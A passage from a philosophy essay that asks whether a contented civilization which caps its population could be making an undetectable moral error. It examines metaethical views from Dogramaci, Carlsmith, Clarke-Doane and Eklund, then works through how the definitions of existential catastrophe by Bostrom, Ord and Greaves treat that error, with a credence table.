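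His answer relies on a principle he calls Truth-Max. What people's beliefs are about depends on facts such as how they use their words and what surrounds them. According to Truth-Max, the correct interpretation of their beliefs is the one that makes as many of them true as possible, within certain constraints. People can still be massively mistaken. If someone kidnapped you overnight and turned you into a brain in a vat, most of your beliefs about your new surroundings would be false, though in time you would form true ones again.

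Dogramaci applies this to morality at the level of whole communities. Individuals defer to their community about what moral words mean, so a racist congressman cannot make himself right by using a private concept. But a community's moral word applies to whatever its members typically apply it to. Suppose an Aztec says that cutting out a sacrificial victim's heart is permissible, and an ancient Egyptian says it is not. According to Dogramaci, they have different concepts of permission, so they do not disagree and both may be speaking the truth.

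The people of the small civilization will have spent a billion years calling it good to cure diseases and keep promises. Truth-Max implies that most of these everyday judgments are true. Their rejection of the total view is a single theoretical claim, and it could still be false if the relation that best fits their everyday use of "better" happens to rank larger populations higher. Truth-Max does not guarantee that reflection would reveal the error. It limits how many mistakes a community can make, but one mistake about population could matter more than all the others combined.

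But if the small population is one of the things they constantly praise, their praise helps determine what "better" means. An outsider who says they ought to grow may then be right in her language while they are right in theirs. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons criticize views like this for implying that rival communities do not disagree. Such views also make moral reform puzzling, because the first person to condemn a practice that everyone around her approves of seems to be misusing their word.

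The outsider could object that the ten billion have the wrong concept of "better". Dogramaci thinks no deeper standard could make one set of moral concepts the right one, an attitude the philosopher Matti Eklund calls complacent. If Dogramaci is right, the outsider has nothing left to accuse the ten billion of, but if he is wrong, a community could say only true things about what is "better" and still miss what matters.

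### The coherent Caligula

The small civilization is an easy case for anyone who denies that ideal reflection can go wrong, because its people are kind and content. Allan Gibbard devised a much harder one, an ideally coherent version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to torture people. This Caligula knows all the facts, reasons without error and would still want to torture people after any amount of reflection.

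On Smith's account, the mere possibility of a fully rational person like Caligula would mean that torture is not wrong for anyone, because fully rational people would not all oppose it. Smith therefore has to say that Caligula's desires are not fully rational. Christine Korsgaard offers one way to defend this claim. As Walden explains, she thinks that anyone who engages in practical reasoning is committed to Kant's Categorical Imperative, from which specific duties follow. Caligula would then be violating a principle he is already committed to.

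Street accepts that the coherent Caligula has no reason to stop, but other people's values may give them excellent reasons to lock him up. She also argues that perfectly coherent eccentrics would be much stranger than brief descriptions suggest. Parfit, for example, imagines a man who cares about pleasure and pain but is indifferent to any agony he will suffer on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Street's interpretations of the case, including one on which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having scheduled a painful operation for that day. He is then more like several people in conflict than a single coherent person. This reply doesn't work for Caligula, whose preferences need not change from day to day.

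Dogramaci thinks his own view handles Caligula better. On this view, when people in an ordinary community say that Caligula should not torture anyone, their claim is true despite his unusual values. But a whole community of coherent Caligulas, with its own long-established moral vocabulary, could say truly that torture is "right" in its own sense of the word.

Gloor thinks morality involves taking some kind of impartial standpoint, so he could also reply that someone who ignores everyone else's interests is answering a different question. This explains how ideal people could agree about morality even if Caligula never agreed with them.

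These replies do little to settle what the small civilization should do. Both the total view and the average view are impartial. The ten billion torture no one, and a principle can forbid mistreating people without determining how many people there should be. So even if a philosopher showed that every ideal reasoner would condemn Caligula, that would give no reason to expect them to agree about population. Caligula is still a problem for anyone who clears the ten billion of moral error because they would reject the total view after ideal reflection. That person must either clear Caligula too or explain why his reflection doesn't count.

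### Choosing how to reflect

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that ideal reflection is a single process. He discusses "idealizing subjectivism", the view mentioned earlier on which an idealized version of each person determines what that person should value. One of his examples is Cindy, who tries to increase average welfare but would try to increase total welfare instead if she learned more about the counterintuitive implications of her current goal. Idealizing subjectivism is attractive partly because it explains how Cindy can be wrong now. But increasing total welfare has counterintuitive implications too, and someone else might switch from total to average welfare after learning about them.

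One way to choose a process of reflection is to find one that is best for everyone, whatever their attitudes, and the obvious candidate is to give people full information. Carlsmith points out that a being with full information would be nothing like a well-read human. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons he cannot explain to the original Joe, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake. It is unclear whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has just become alien.

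Full information may not determine a single answer either, because people who learn everything in different orders might end up with different values. Suppose there were two copies of the small civilization's library. Readers in one start with the Repugnant Conclusion and come to distrust the total view, while readers in the other start with the implausible consequences of the average view. Both groups eventually read every book, but by then they may weigh the same arguments differently.

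Another option is to use whatever process people actually endorse. But they may endorse several incompatible ones, or none in particular. This option also makes it impossible for them to be wrong about the process. Carlsmith notes that some people might endorse a process that locks in their values before they have learned much.

It is circular to reply that they would choose a better process if they were more idealized, because that does not say how to idealize them. A process also isn't justified just because it leads people to endorse it afterwards. Someone who brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you grateful for it. So if the ten billion approve of the deliberations that led them to reject the total view, their approval is very weak evidence that they deliberated well.

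Carlsmith considers two replies on behalf of idealization. The first is that many sensible processes might lead to roughly the same conclusions, so it would hardly matter which one people used. The second is that some vagueness might be harmless. No one can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are still bald. Similarly, most idealized versions of a person might agree about a great deal even if they disagreed about some things, and that agreement might be enough to guide the actual person.

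The second reply works best where most versions of a person would agree. For example, hardly any version of a decent person would want to maximize the world's supply of helium. Agreement is less likely on population, because capable people who know the same arguments already disagree about it. If half the sensible processes of reflection would lead the ten billion to favor growth and half would not, then on this view there may be no fact about whether they have lost 99% of what they could have achieved.

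Agreement would not remove every doubt, either. Carlsmith imagines a dangerous idea that every version of him would come to accept on the way to full information, whatever precautions he takes, and that is still in some sense wrong. A realist can easily call the idea wrong, but an idealizing subjectivist has trouble doing so because, on that view, there is no standard of value beyond what those versions of him would accept. Subjectivists must therefore explain away the intuition, which realists share, that the idea would still be an error.

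Even errors that these views were supposed to allow for depend on which process counts as ideal. Suppose the ten billion forbid all further discussion of population because they sincerely think a wise people settles such questions this way. If their actual attitudes determine which process is ideal, the ban is part of ideal reflection and suppresses nothing. To call it suppression, a subjectivist has to say that they ought to have reflected more openly, even though they do not value openness.

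## The case that a moral truth which moves no one has no claim on anyone

Suppose moral realism and the total view are both true, but the small civilization will never act on the total view. Its people may have rejected the view, or they may have proved it long ago and kept their population at ten billion anyway. Their lives go just as they would if the view were false, so it is fair to ask why its truth should matter to them. Someone can ask this and still accept that moral truths don't depend on what people think, so a realist has to explain what such truths have to do with people who will never care about them.

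### Reasons that start from what people care about

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams argues that a person has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning from what she already cares about could lead her to do it. What she cares about includes her loyalties and projects as well as her desires. She can still be mistaken about her reasons if she has the facts wrong, as when someone takes a glass of petrol for gin, an example of Williams's that Smith later used.

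Williams also discusses Owen Wingrave, a young man in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. If no sound reasoning from his own concerns would lead him to enlist, then on Williams's account he has no reason to enlist.

On the same account, whether the ten billion have a reason to enlarge their population depends on what they care about. If they care about happiness wherever it occurs, sound reasoning might lead them to do so. If they care only about people who already exist, it probably would not, and the total view could then be true without giving any of them a reason to do anything.

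The obvious reply is that a wrongdoer's indifference does not cancel the wrong. Williams later considered a man who is brutal to his wife and cares about nothing that would lead him to treat her better. Williams accepts that people can call the man cruel and selfish and say that it would be better if he were kinder, but he denies that the man has a reason to be kinder. T. M. Scanlon objects that people who criticize the man this way usually mean that he fails to see a reason he does have, namely what he is doing to her.

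Even if Williams is right, the man's wife suffers just as much. Similarly, the ten billion might lose value even if they had no reason to grow, just as they might lose it without failing in any duty. But the wife's suffering makes it easy to see that things have gone badly, whether or not her husband cares. The people the small civilization never creates do not suffer, so the example gives much less support to the claim that their absence is a loss.

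### A rival to every "ought"

Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University, argues that even knowing exactly what one ought to do does not settle what to do. He develops the argument in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) and returns to it in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to Timothy Williamson, who defends realism. In the reply, he makes this argument while accepting that there are mind-independent truths about what people ought to do and that people know many of them.

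In *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane asks what would follow if ethics worked like geometry. Euclid assumed that if two straight lines cross a third and lean towards each other, they must eventually meet. This is true in Euclid's geometry but not in hyperbolic geometry, and mathematicians who know this have nothing left to dispute about which pure geometry is correct. If ethics were the same, there would be other properties similar to being what people ought to do. Clarke-Doane elsewhere calls one of them being what people "shought" to do. Suppose that people in some situation ought to kill one person to save five, but shought not to. Learning both facts would not settle the question as it does in geometry, because someone would still have to decide whether to kill the one.

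Clarke-Doane calls this the New Open Question Argument, after an argument by G. E. Moore. Moore pointed out that someone could know that an act would produce the most pleasure, or had any other descriptive property, and still sensibly wonder whether it was good. Clarke-Doane thinks she could also know that it was good, and that she ought to do it, and still wonder whether to do it. One version of his argument has five steps:

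1. Suppose that knowing we ought to kill the one is enough to settle whether to do it.
2. Then it would still settle the matter if we learned something else as well.
3. Now define "shought" so that we shought not to kill the one. We know both facts.
4. Knowing both facts does not settle whether to kill the one.
5. So knowing that we ought to kill the one was not enough either.

Step 2 relies on the logical rule that a conclusion which follows from some premises still follows if someone adds more. This rule may not hold for practical questions. Knowing that a restaurant is cheap may settle where to eat until you learn that its food poisons people. Clarke-Doane could answer that the price never settled the question by itself. Step 4 is more doubtful, because "shought" is an invented word, and someone who knows what she ought to do might ignore it.

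"Shought" is harder to ignore if people live by it. Imagine two civilizations of ten billion people who know every fact, including that they ought to enlarge their populations and that they shought not to. The people of the first have always done what they ought to do, so they grow to a trillion, while the people of the second have always done what they shought to do, so they stay at ten billion. A visitor could not correct the second civilization by teaching it anything, because its people already agree that they ought to grow. If she added that they ought to do what they ought to do, they would agree again, and reply that they shought to do what they shought to do.

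These people deliberate carefully and act on their conclusions, so they are neither apathetic nor weak-willed. This is why Clarke-Doane insists that his argument is about deliberation, not motivation. The total view has no effect on them because they guide their lives by something else, and any further moral fact the visitor cited against them would have a rival of its own.

### When a rival is a real alternative

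Most rivals to "ought" can be ignored when deciding what to do. Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, defines one that covers everything people ought to do except helping someone cross the street on a Thursday. The property exists, but no one needs to think about it before helping someone cross on a Thursday. Eklund concludes that a rival is serious only if a word for it could have the same "normative role" as our word "ought". McPherson, in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, explains that this is roughly the word's role in the inferences people make after applying it.

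A thought experiment by Horgan and Timmons shows how two words could play the same role but apply to different things. People on Moral Twin Earth use moral words much as we do, but our use of "good" tracks the consequences of acts, while theirs tracks whether acts conform to certain duties. On some theories of meaning, the two words refer to different properties, so we never really disagree with them. Horgan and Timmons reject this consequence. *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (Clarke-Doane 2024) raises a problem that no theory of meaning could solve. Even if both words referred to the same property, people could find out which property that was and still have to decide whether to act on it or on the other one.

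Eklund imagines a community like this, whose "ought" has the same role as ours but applies to different acts. He finds it very hard to say what we would be asking if we asked whether to use our concepts or theirs. If we ask which concepts we ought to use, the answer seems to be ours, and if they ask the same thing in their own language, the answer seems to be theirs. Asking a purely descriptive question, such as which concepts are older, changes the subject. Eklund calls someone an "ardent realist" if they think there is a further question here, with a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

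The small civilization might be such a community. If its word "better" has the same role as ours but does not rank the larger population higher, we and its ten billion people can each be right in our own language, as Dogramaci's theory also allowed. An ordinary realist can accept this, but only an ardent realist can add that the ten billion are living by the wrong concept.

Eklund mentions that a realist could avoid this result by holding that a word's normative role determines what it refers to. Any word that people use as we use "better" would then refer to the same property, and the ten billion would have a false belief about it. But the realist has to explain how the role could fix the reference so precisely, given how differently people apply such words.

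Eklund also doubts that Clarke-Doane has identified anything that remains open once people know what they ought to do. If deliberation is complete only when someone feels moved to act, moral knowledge may leave it incomplete, as externalists about motivation have long said. If it is complete when someone reaches her last conclusion, that conclusion may well be "I ought to do this". Clarke-Doane's own view is that deliberation ends in an intention, and that people must settle on one because they can only do one thing. But Eklund points out that having to arrive at one answer does not make any answer correct. Each of the two civilizations must have some policy on population, but this does not show that either policy is right.

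### Whether reality favors one of the concepts

In *What do you mean “This isn’t the question”?*, Enoch and McPherson (2016) criticize Scanlon's view that claims about reasons can be true without any special part of reality to make them so. They imagine a community of "schmeasoners", who criticize and evaluate one another as coherently as we do but appeal to "schmeasons" where we appeal to reasons. It seems bad that they respond to schmeasons, but they can complain that it is "schbad" that we respond to reasons, and nothing in Scanlon's account seems to favor either side. Enoch and McPherson think a realist should say that only people who respond to reasons are tracking the normative structure of reality, which is the kind of answer an ardent realist needs.

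They compare the schmeasoners to people who have the concept "grue" instead of "green". Roughly, something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. People who sorted things this way could say many true things about the world, but they would divide it up badly.

Clarke-Doane replies that the question of which concepts fit reality best is either normative or not. If it is not, learning that ours do is like learning that something is brown, and has no bearing on what to do. If it is, there is a rival way of fitting reality, and people have to decide which one to care about. He also borrows an example from Eklund in which two communities apply the word "tasty" to different foods, and one of them likes the foods that contain a particular chemical element. That community's word matches a division in nature, but nobody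 would conclude that its members have better taste.

The comparison with "grue" also fails in an important way. People who expect every emerald to be grue will be surprised when the date passes and the next one they dig up is green, but neither the schmeasoners nor the ten billion will ever be surprised in this way.

Still, people who ask what they ought to do seem to want more than just another standard. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Authoritative Normativity*, describe someone who concludes that morality requires her to stay and help, while prudence favors taking the money and running. When she then asks what she ought to do, she does not seem to want a third standard with no more authority than the other two. In another paper, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) explain that authoritative normativity would settle what people really and truly should do, but that some philosophers deny that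 it exists and others deny that the idea makes sense. If it exists and favors the total view, the ten billion have missed something important, whatever concepts they use.

If Clarke-Doane's argument is sound, it applies to every moral truth, including those people know and act on. Knowing that human extinction would be terrible would leave open whether to prevent it, just as knowing that the total view is true would leave open whether to grow. So the argument gives no reason to ignore undetectable errors while still worrying about detectable ones. People who accept it and still want to prevent extinction are relying on a commitment of their own, and they would have to decide whether that commitment covers losses that nobody will ever recognize.

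### The robot and the envelope

Carlsmith imagines a robot built to assume that a platinum chest deep inside Mount Everest holds an envelope containing a formula for ranking possible worlds. The robot tries to bring about whichever world the formula ranks highest. It may have no way to learn the formula, but Carlsmith uses the story here to ask what matters to people, not what they can know.

As evidence grows that there is no envelope, the robot reasons that without one, no act ranks above any other, so it may as well act as though the envelope exists. It keeps looking for the chest long after everyone else has given up, rather than pursuing whatever it happens to like.

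Carlsmith argues against non-naturalism, the form of realism on which moral facts exist over and above anything science could study. He thinks some philosophers treat these facts as the robot treats the envelope, and he asks whether the rest of us should see ourselves that way. To test this, he imagines learning for certain that there are no such facts and then coming across a deer caught in barbed wire. He thinks he would still free the deer, because it is in pain and wants to get free, and he wants to free it. He also imagines being alone with his friends on a barren planet, where they can create a joyful world or leave only rocks, and thinks they would happily create the joyful world.

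He allows that some people may be like the robot, since this is a question of psychology. But suppose most people are not, and the envelope does exist and contains a formula that ranks a trillion happy people above ten billion. People who would free the deer without checking the envelope may see no need to check it about population either. On this view, a hidden moral truth matters only to people who already care about such truths.

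A realist can object that the envelope misrepresents moral truth. Nagel thinks the badness of a burn is a feature of the pain itself, not an instruction stored somewhere else. Someone who frees the deer because it is in agony has therefore noticed what matters and need not consult anything else.

The story also depends on a kind person finding the deer. Someone else might prefer to watch it die. Carlsmith agrees that people can go terribly wrong, but he thinks this happens when they fail to see clearly what they are doing and what they want. This explanation does not cover someone like the coherent Caligula, who sees both clearly. A realist can say that the deer's agony is bad regardless of who finds it.

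The barren planet case is closer to the problem of the small civilization, since the friends there create people who would not otherwise exist. But the friends do it because they want to, while the ten billion have no such wish and already have a joyful world. If there is no moral truth beyond what people would want when they see clearly, and the ten billion see clearly, then they have missed nothing.

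### Moral objections to hidden facts

Some critics think it is immoral to let such facts decide what matters. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* (2016), Melis Erdur objects to the idea that genocide is wrong because of an independent moral reality. She thinks this gets the moral reasons wrong, since what should matter is what genocide does to people. But she also denies that genocide is wrong because of anyone's attitudes, so her argument doesn't support the view that ideal reflection makes moral claims true.

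In *A Dilemma for Non-Naturalists* (2020), Matthew Bedke asks how a non-naturalist would respond to news about the moral facts. Suppose an oracle who has never been wrong told her that these facts favor torturing children. If she began to approve of it, she would be immoral. If she did not, she would be irrational, because she thinks that these are the facts that make acts right or wrong.

Max Khan Hayward applies the objection to personal relationships in *Immoral Realism* (2019). Non-natural facts have no effects, so a person's experience could be the same whether or not those facts exist. A non-naturalist must therefore admit that she might be wrong to think that her partner matters, even if she knows everything about their life together. Hayward thinks that making her commitment to her partner depend on such facts is a kind of betrayal.

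Realists have a good reply to Erdur. They can agree that genocide is wrong because of what it does to its victims, and add only that it would be wrong for that reason even if everyone approved of it. Independence then describes the conditions under which genocide is wrong and is not an extra reason to oppose it.

A common answer to Bedke's dilemma is that basic moral principles could not have been different. If an oracle announced that two and two make five, the sensible response would be to stop trusting the oracle, and the same goes for an oracle that recommends torture. This answer is less effective against Hayward, because people can be unsure about something that could not have been otherwise, as when a student wonders whether a theorem is true. The non-naturalist still has to admit some doubt, however small, about whether her partner matters.

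But it is also dangerous to refuse to let any unwelcome moral truth change one's commitments. A slaveholder might have said that nothing could persuade him to give up his way of life, and he should have been more open to persuasion. His critics could at least point to the suffering of the people he enslaved. Erdur and Hayward can say, without appealing to independent moral facts, that this suffering should have persuaded him.

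The moral objections are strongest when the imagined truth is monstrous, and the total view is not monstrous in the case of the small civilization. If an oracle told its ten billion people that adding more happy people would make the world better, they could act on this without betraying or hurting anyone. They might find it odd to take instructions about population from an oracle, but they would not have to become worse people to follow them. The objections therefore give them little reason to resist this truth, though they do give them reason to resist some other hidden truths.

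But a realist who is unsure what the moral truth is cannot rule out the monstrous cases so easily. In *Ethics and the Question of What to Do* (2023), Risberg appeals to the possibility that the normative truths are dramatically different from what people think they are. This is part of his case for noncognitivism about what to do, the view that settling what to do is not a matter of believing a fact. If the truth turned out to favor torture, people could accept this and still refuse to torture anyone.

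### Caring about goodness, whatever it turns out to be

A hidden moral truth would matter to people who care about the good *de dicto*, meaning whatever turns out to be good. People can also care *de re* about particular things, such as their children's happiness, without thinking of those things as good. A mother who cares in this second way would still care about her children's happiness if she discovered that it was not good, but a purely *de dicto* concern would fade.

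Smith's charge that purely *de dicto* concern is a fetish seems right about her, and about rescues too. Clarke-Doane points out that to decide whether to help a drowning child, people need to know that the child is drowning and that they can help, but not that helping would be good. He thinks they should help even if it somehow were not good. Williams made a similar point about a man who can save only one of two people in danger and chooses his wife. If he saves her partly because he has concluded that morality permits it, he has had "one thought too many".

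Clarke-Doane uses this to answer Sarah McGrath's objection that there may be no rivals to properties like goodness. He replies that even if goodness had no rival, people could still ask whether to consult it at all, and many realists already think people should not do so in everyday life. McGrath suggests that moral theories might still explain why the right things to do are right, but Clarke-Doane thinks this would leave moral theory no more practical than psychology.

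But people do not always know which particular things to care about. Suppose a kind woman begins to wonder whether it is wrong to eat fish. She loves her family and friends, but she cannot learn from loving them whether fish matter. If she looks into the question and is prepared to change her diet, it is probably because she wants to avoid doing wrong, whatever that turns out to involve. This *de dicto* concern is not fetishistic. It can lead her to care about fish for their own sake, and it does not compete with her love for her family.

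A civilization fixing its population for a billion years is much more like this woman than like someone who sees a person drowning in a pond. It faces no emergency and has plenty of time, and the people deciding cannot rely on their affection for those who would never exist. It would be strange to tell them that asking what is really best is one thought too many.

If the ten billion do want to do what is best, whatever that is, then even Williams's account may give them a reason to grow, because they care about getting the answer right. They might never discover this reason, just as the person with the petrol might never discover what was in her glass. But Williams required a sound route from what people care about to what they have reason to do, and it is hard to say what that route would be if even ideal reflection would not lead the ten billion to the total view.

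## How definitions of existential catastrophe and security treat an undetectable moral error

Whether the small civilization's ten billion people have a reason to increase their number is a separate question from whether fixing their population was an existential catastrophe. Even if the total view is true and they lost 99% of what they could have achieved, the answer to the second question depends on what "existential catastrophe" means. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, mostly with extinction and dictatorship in mind, and these give different results for a mistake that nobody will ever recognize.

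### Lost potential and lost expectations

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He divides such disasters into four classes. In extinction, humanity dies out early. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. In flawed realization, humanity reaches technological maturity but can achieve only a small part of the possible value, and cannot feasibly fix this. In subsequent ruination, it starts with good prospects but later permanently loses them.

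How the small civilization is classified depends on its technology. If the population rule keeps it from ever reaching technological maturity, it has stagnated permanently, and Bostrom counts this as an existential catastrophe whichever theory of value is true. But a civilization can be mature without using everything it could build. If this one is mature, its future is a flawed realization if the total view is true, and not an existential catastrophe if the average view is true. This holds even though everyone is content, since one of Bostrom's examples of a flawed realization is a future with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient.

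Bostrom also charts risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and the population rule does not fit anywhere on the chart. To count as existential there, a risk must threaten to kill people or permanently and drastically lower their quality of life, across almost all future generations. The rule does neither, and its only harm, if it is one, is that other people never exist.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, find a problem with requiring that an existential catastrophe destroy humanity's potential permanently. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. People should try to prevent this for the same reasons as any existential catastrophe, so it seems to be one. But if humanity does escape, its potential was not permanently destroyed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define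 an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value is lost.

In this definition, "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world, so the definition depends on who "we" are. If "we" are the ten billion, an error that survives all their reflection involves no loss of value, since they don't want the extra people. If "we" are people alive today, we disagree about population ethics, so there is no single answer. A realist who wants the definition to cover undetectable error has to define "value" in a way that doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

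In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves asks what "potential" could mean. If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, then almost nothing can destroy it, because there is a tiny chance that a random quantum fluctuation would restore even an extinct humanity. Ord also considers defining potential as how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves objects that this leaves out many cases people worry about, such as permanent dictatorships, where the problem is that no one expects humanity to act well.

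The second reading has a similar problem with the small civilization. Suppose the ten billion could repeal their rule whenever they liked but never do. On this reading their potential is intact, because a humanity that acted as well as it could would repeal the rule immediately. But people who reconsider the question every century and always reach the same wrong answer lose just as much as people whose constitution forbids them to change the rule. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is the same as expected value.

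### A catastrophe that most people never learn of

Greaves assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad, and defines an existential catastrophe as any event about that bad or worse. One of her examples is extreme climate change that greatly and permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making humanity die out sooner. The small civilization's laws have a similar effect on population, but without making anyone poorer.

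According to her actual-value definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much would disappear if humanity immediately and painlessly died out. No one can be sure beforehand which events meet this definition. A dictatorship that everyone expects to last forever might collapse next year, in which case it probably wasn't an existential catastrophe.

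The actual-value definition also gives odd results for trivial acts. Helping a stranger across the road can change who is born later, and a chain of such effects might lead to a permanent dictatorship a century from now. If it did, helping the stranger would have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but possibly correct. Calling the act a catastrophe would not mean that anyone should have tried to stop it, because refusing to help could just as easily have led to a dictatorship.

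An expected-value definition avoids this result, but it has to specify whose probabilities count and how an event changes them. Greaves tests the options on a case she calls Secret Lock-in, the dictatorship from the first section that AI technology has made permanent without most people knowing. Intuitively, the catastrophe happens when the regime takes over. But if a catastrophe is an event that lowers people's expectations, the takeover may not qualify, because most people still rationally expect to recover. If they later discovered the truth, their expectations would fall sharply, so the discovery would be the catastrophe. Defining a catastrophe by what someone should expect on learning that the event has happened doesn't solve the problem, because learning of the discovery would be strong evidence that the regime is permanent.

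Greaves prefers to ask what would happen *if* the event occurred, without letting it count as evidence about anything it doesn't cause. Philosophers call this counterfactual imaging. Finding proof that the regime is permanent would not make it any more permanent, so the discovery causes no loss. A takeover by a regime that really is permanent would cause an enormous loss, whether or not anyone noticed. Her expected-value definition says that an event C is an existential catastrophe when

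E(V, p) − E(V, p_C) > α × (E(V, p) − E(V, p_X))

- V is the value of each possible course of history.
- p is the probability of each course of history, given all the evidence that the person judging the event has at the time.
- E(V, p) is the expected value of the future on those probabilities.
- p_C is what the probabilities become on the supposition that C happens.
- p_X is what they become on the supposition that humanity immediately and painlessly dies out.
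- α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

The left side is the expected value that C would destroy, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy. With α at 50%, an event is an existential catastrophe if it would destroy more than half as much expected value as extinction would.

The hidden fact in Secret Lock-in is about technology, whereas the ten billion don't know the value function, V. Greaves holds V fixed, so an event can change the expected value of the future only by changing how probable each course of history is. The ten billion could agree with a visitor on every probability in p and still disagree about whether their rule was a catastrophe.

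### The population rule under each definition

One way to apply the formula to the small civilization is to let V be the true value function, whatever anyone thinks it is. The definition then allows for ignorance about the dictators' technology but not about morality. Whether their rule is a catastrophe depends on whether the total view is true, as it does under the actual-value definition.

A definition of existential risk can also take into account uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, and Bostrom gives a reason to do so. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other important effects. Someone who isn't sure whether biodiversity is valuable in itself, but is sure that losing it would do no good, has a reason to prevent the event. Bostrom therefore counts a situation as an existential risk if people reasonably judge that its outcome might be existentially bad, even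 if nothing about it is in fact bad.

Let the future be worth 1 without the population rule and 0 if humanity dies out now. With the rule, it is worth 1 if average welfare matters and 0.01 if total welfare does. (This assumes that future people would live much better than past ones, since otherwise extinction would not be a great loss on the average view.) In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) explain what such numbers mean by comparing gambles. If the small civilization is worth 0.01, then a 2% chance of the larger population, with a 98% chance of immediate extinction, is better than the small civilization for certain. Many people who like the total view in the abstract would hesitate to accept this.

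On the actual-value definition, the rule is an existential catastrophe if the total view is true, because it then destroys 99% of the future's value. If the average view is true, the rule destroys none of that value and is not an existential catastrophe. How confident anyone is in either theory doesn't affect whether the rule counts as one.

Under the expected-value definition, the verdict depends on the judge's credence *c* in the total view, with the remaining 1 − *c* in the average view. Without the rule, the future is worth 1 on both theories. With it, the expected value is 0.01*c* + (1 − *c*), or 1 − 0.99*c*. The rule therefore destroys 0.99*c* of expected value, while extinction would destroy 1. The rule is an existential catastrophe only if *c* is above about 0.505 with the threshold at one half, or above about 0.91 with the threshold at nine tenths.

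| Credence in the total view | Chance that the rule is a catastrophe (actual-value definition) | Expected loss | Catastrophe at one half? (expected-value definition) | Catastrophe at nine tenths? (expected-value definition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.099 | No | No |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.297 | No | No |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.594 | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.941 | Yes | Yes |

For someone with a credence of 0.3, the rule has a 30% chance of being an existential catastrophe on the actual-value definition, but certainly isn't one on the expected-value definition. The expected loss is the same either way, so a person who chooses by expected loss will make the same choice under both definitions, though people disagree about whether to handle moral uncertainty this way. Greaves makes a similar point about dictatorships. Even if "catastrophe" depends on what actually happens, "risk" is about what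 might happen, so preventing a takeover that would probably be permanent still reduces existential risk.

Under the expected-value definition, whether something is a catastrophe also depends on who is judging. If the ten billion have a credence of 0.02 in the total view, their rule isn't a catastrophe relative to that credence, but it is relative to a visitor's credence of 0.7. Greaves accepts this, but says that the probabilities should be those the evidence supports, which may differ from the ones people have. If the ten billion rejected the total view because of a bad argument, the evidence might support a much higher credence than theirs, and an error they failed to notice could still count as a catastrophe. But if they reflected ideally and justifiably became almost certain that the total view is false, no evidence available to them supports calling the rule a catastrophe, even if they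 lost nearly everything because of it.

An error that people know about and ignore is much simpler. If the ten billion proved the total view and kept their rule anyway, *c* would be close to 1, and the rule would be a catastrophe on both of Greaves's definitions even if nobody minded. There would be no loss only if we took "value" in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's sense and read it as what the ten billion themselves care about.

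### Two assumptions behind the numbers

The calculation assumes that the difference between extinction and the larger population matters as much on the average view as on the total view. Gambles with extinction can fix the scale within one theory, but they don't show how its units compare with those of another. If the difference matters ten times as much on the total view, the rule destroys 9.9*c* out of a possible 1 + 9*c*. It is then a catastrophe at the lower threshold if the credence in the total view is at least about 0.09, and at the higher one if the credence is above 0.5. If the difference matters only a tenth as much on the total view, even the lower threshold requires a credence of about 0.91. So people with the same credence in the total view could still disagree about whether the rule was an existential catastrophe.

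The calculation also assumes that the population would have grown without the rule. This is reasonable if the mistake was an oversight or if the rule stopped people from correcting it. But if humans would make the mistake however well they reflected, the population might have stayed at ten billion even without the rule. If the total view is true and the chance of growth without the rule was one in a thousand, the future's expected value was about 0.011 before the rule and 0.01 after it. This loss of about 9% is too small to be a catastrophe on either threshold. The loss would reach the lower threshold only if the chance of growth had been at least slightly above 1%.

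The actual-value definition has the same difficulty. If the population would have stayed small anyway, passing the rule did not cause the loss, and it is hard to find another event that did. This is awkward for a realist, because deeper moral errors are less likely to count as catastrophes under a definition that requires an event. The small civilization is equally far from its best future whether a single vote caused the error or every possible human discussion would have led to it.

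Bostrom's idea of unrealized potential handles this better, since people can fail to realize their potential without any particular event causing the failure. Cotton-Barratt and Ord regard this as a disadvantage, because Bostrom's definition counts a failure to achieve something wonderful as a catastrophe. If life might have arisen on some planet but didn't, they think it is more natural to say that the planet missed a great opportunity than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years. Someone who views the small civilization the same way can agree that its people missed most of what was possible but deny that they suffered a catastrophe.

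### Security with almost nothing left to lose

The small civilization could easily keep existential risk low for good, as Ord's existential security requires. Suppose it has reduced the chance of extinction over the next billion years to one in a thousand. If the total view is true, only 0.01 of the original value remains. The expected further loss is then 0.00001 of the original value, which is very low partly because so little value is left.

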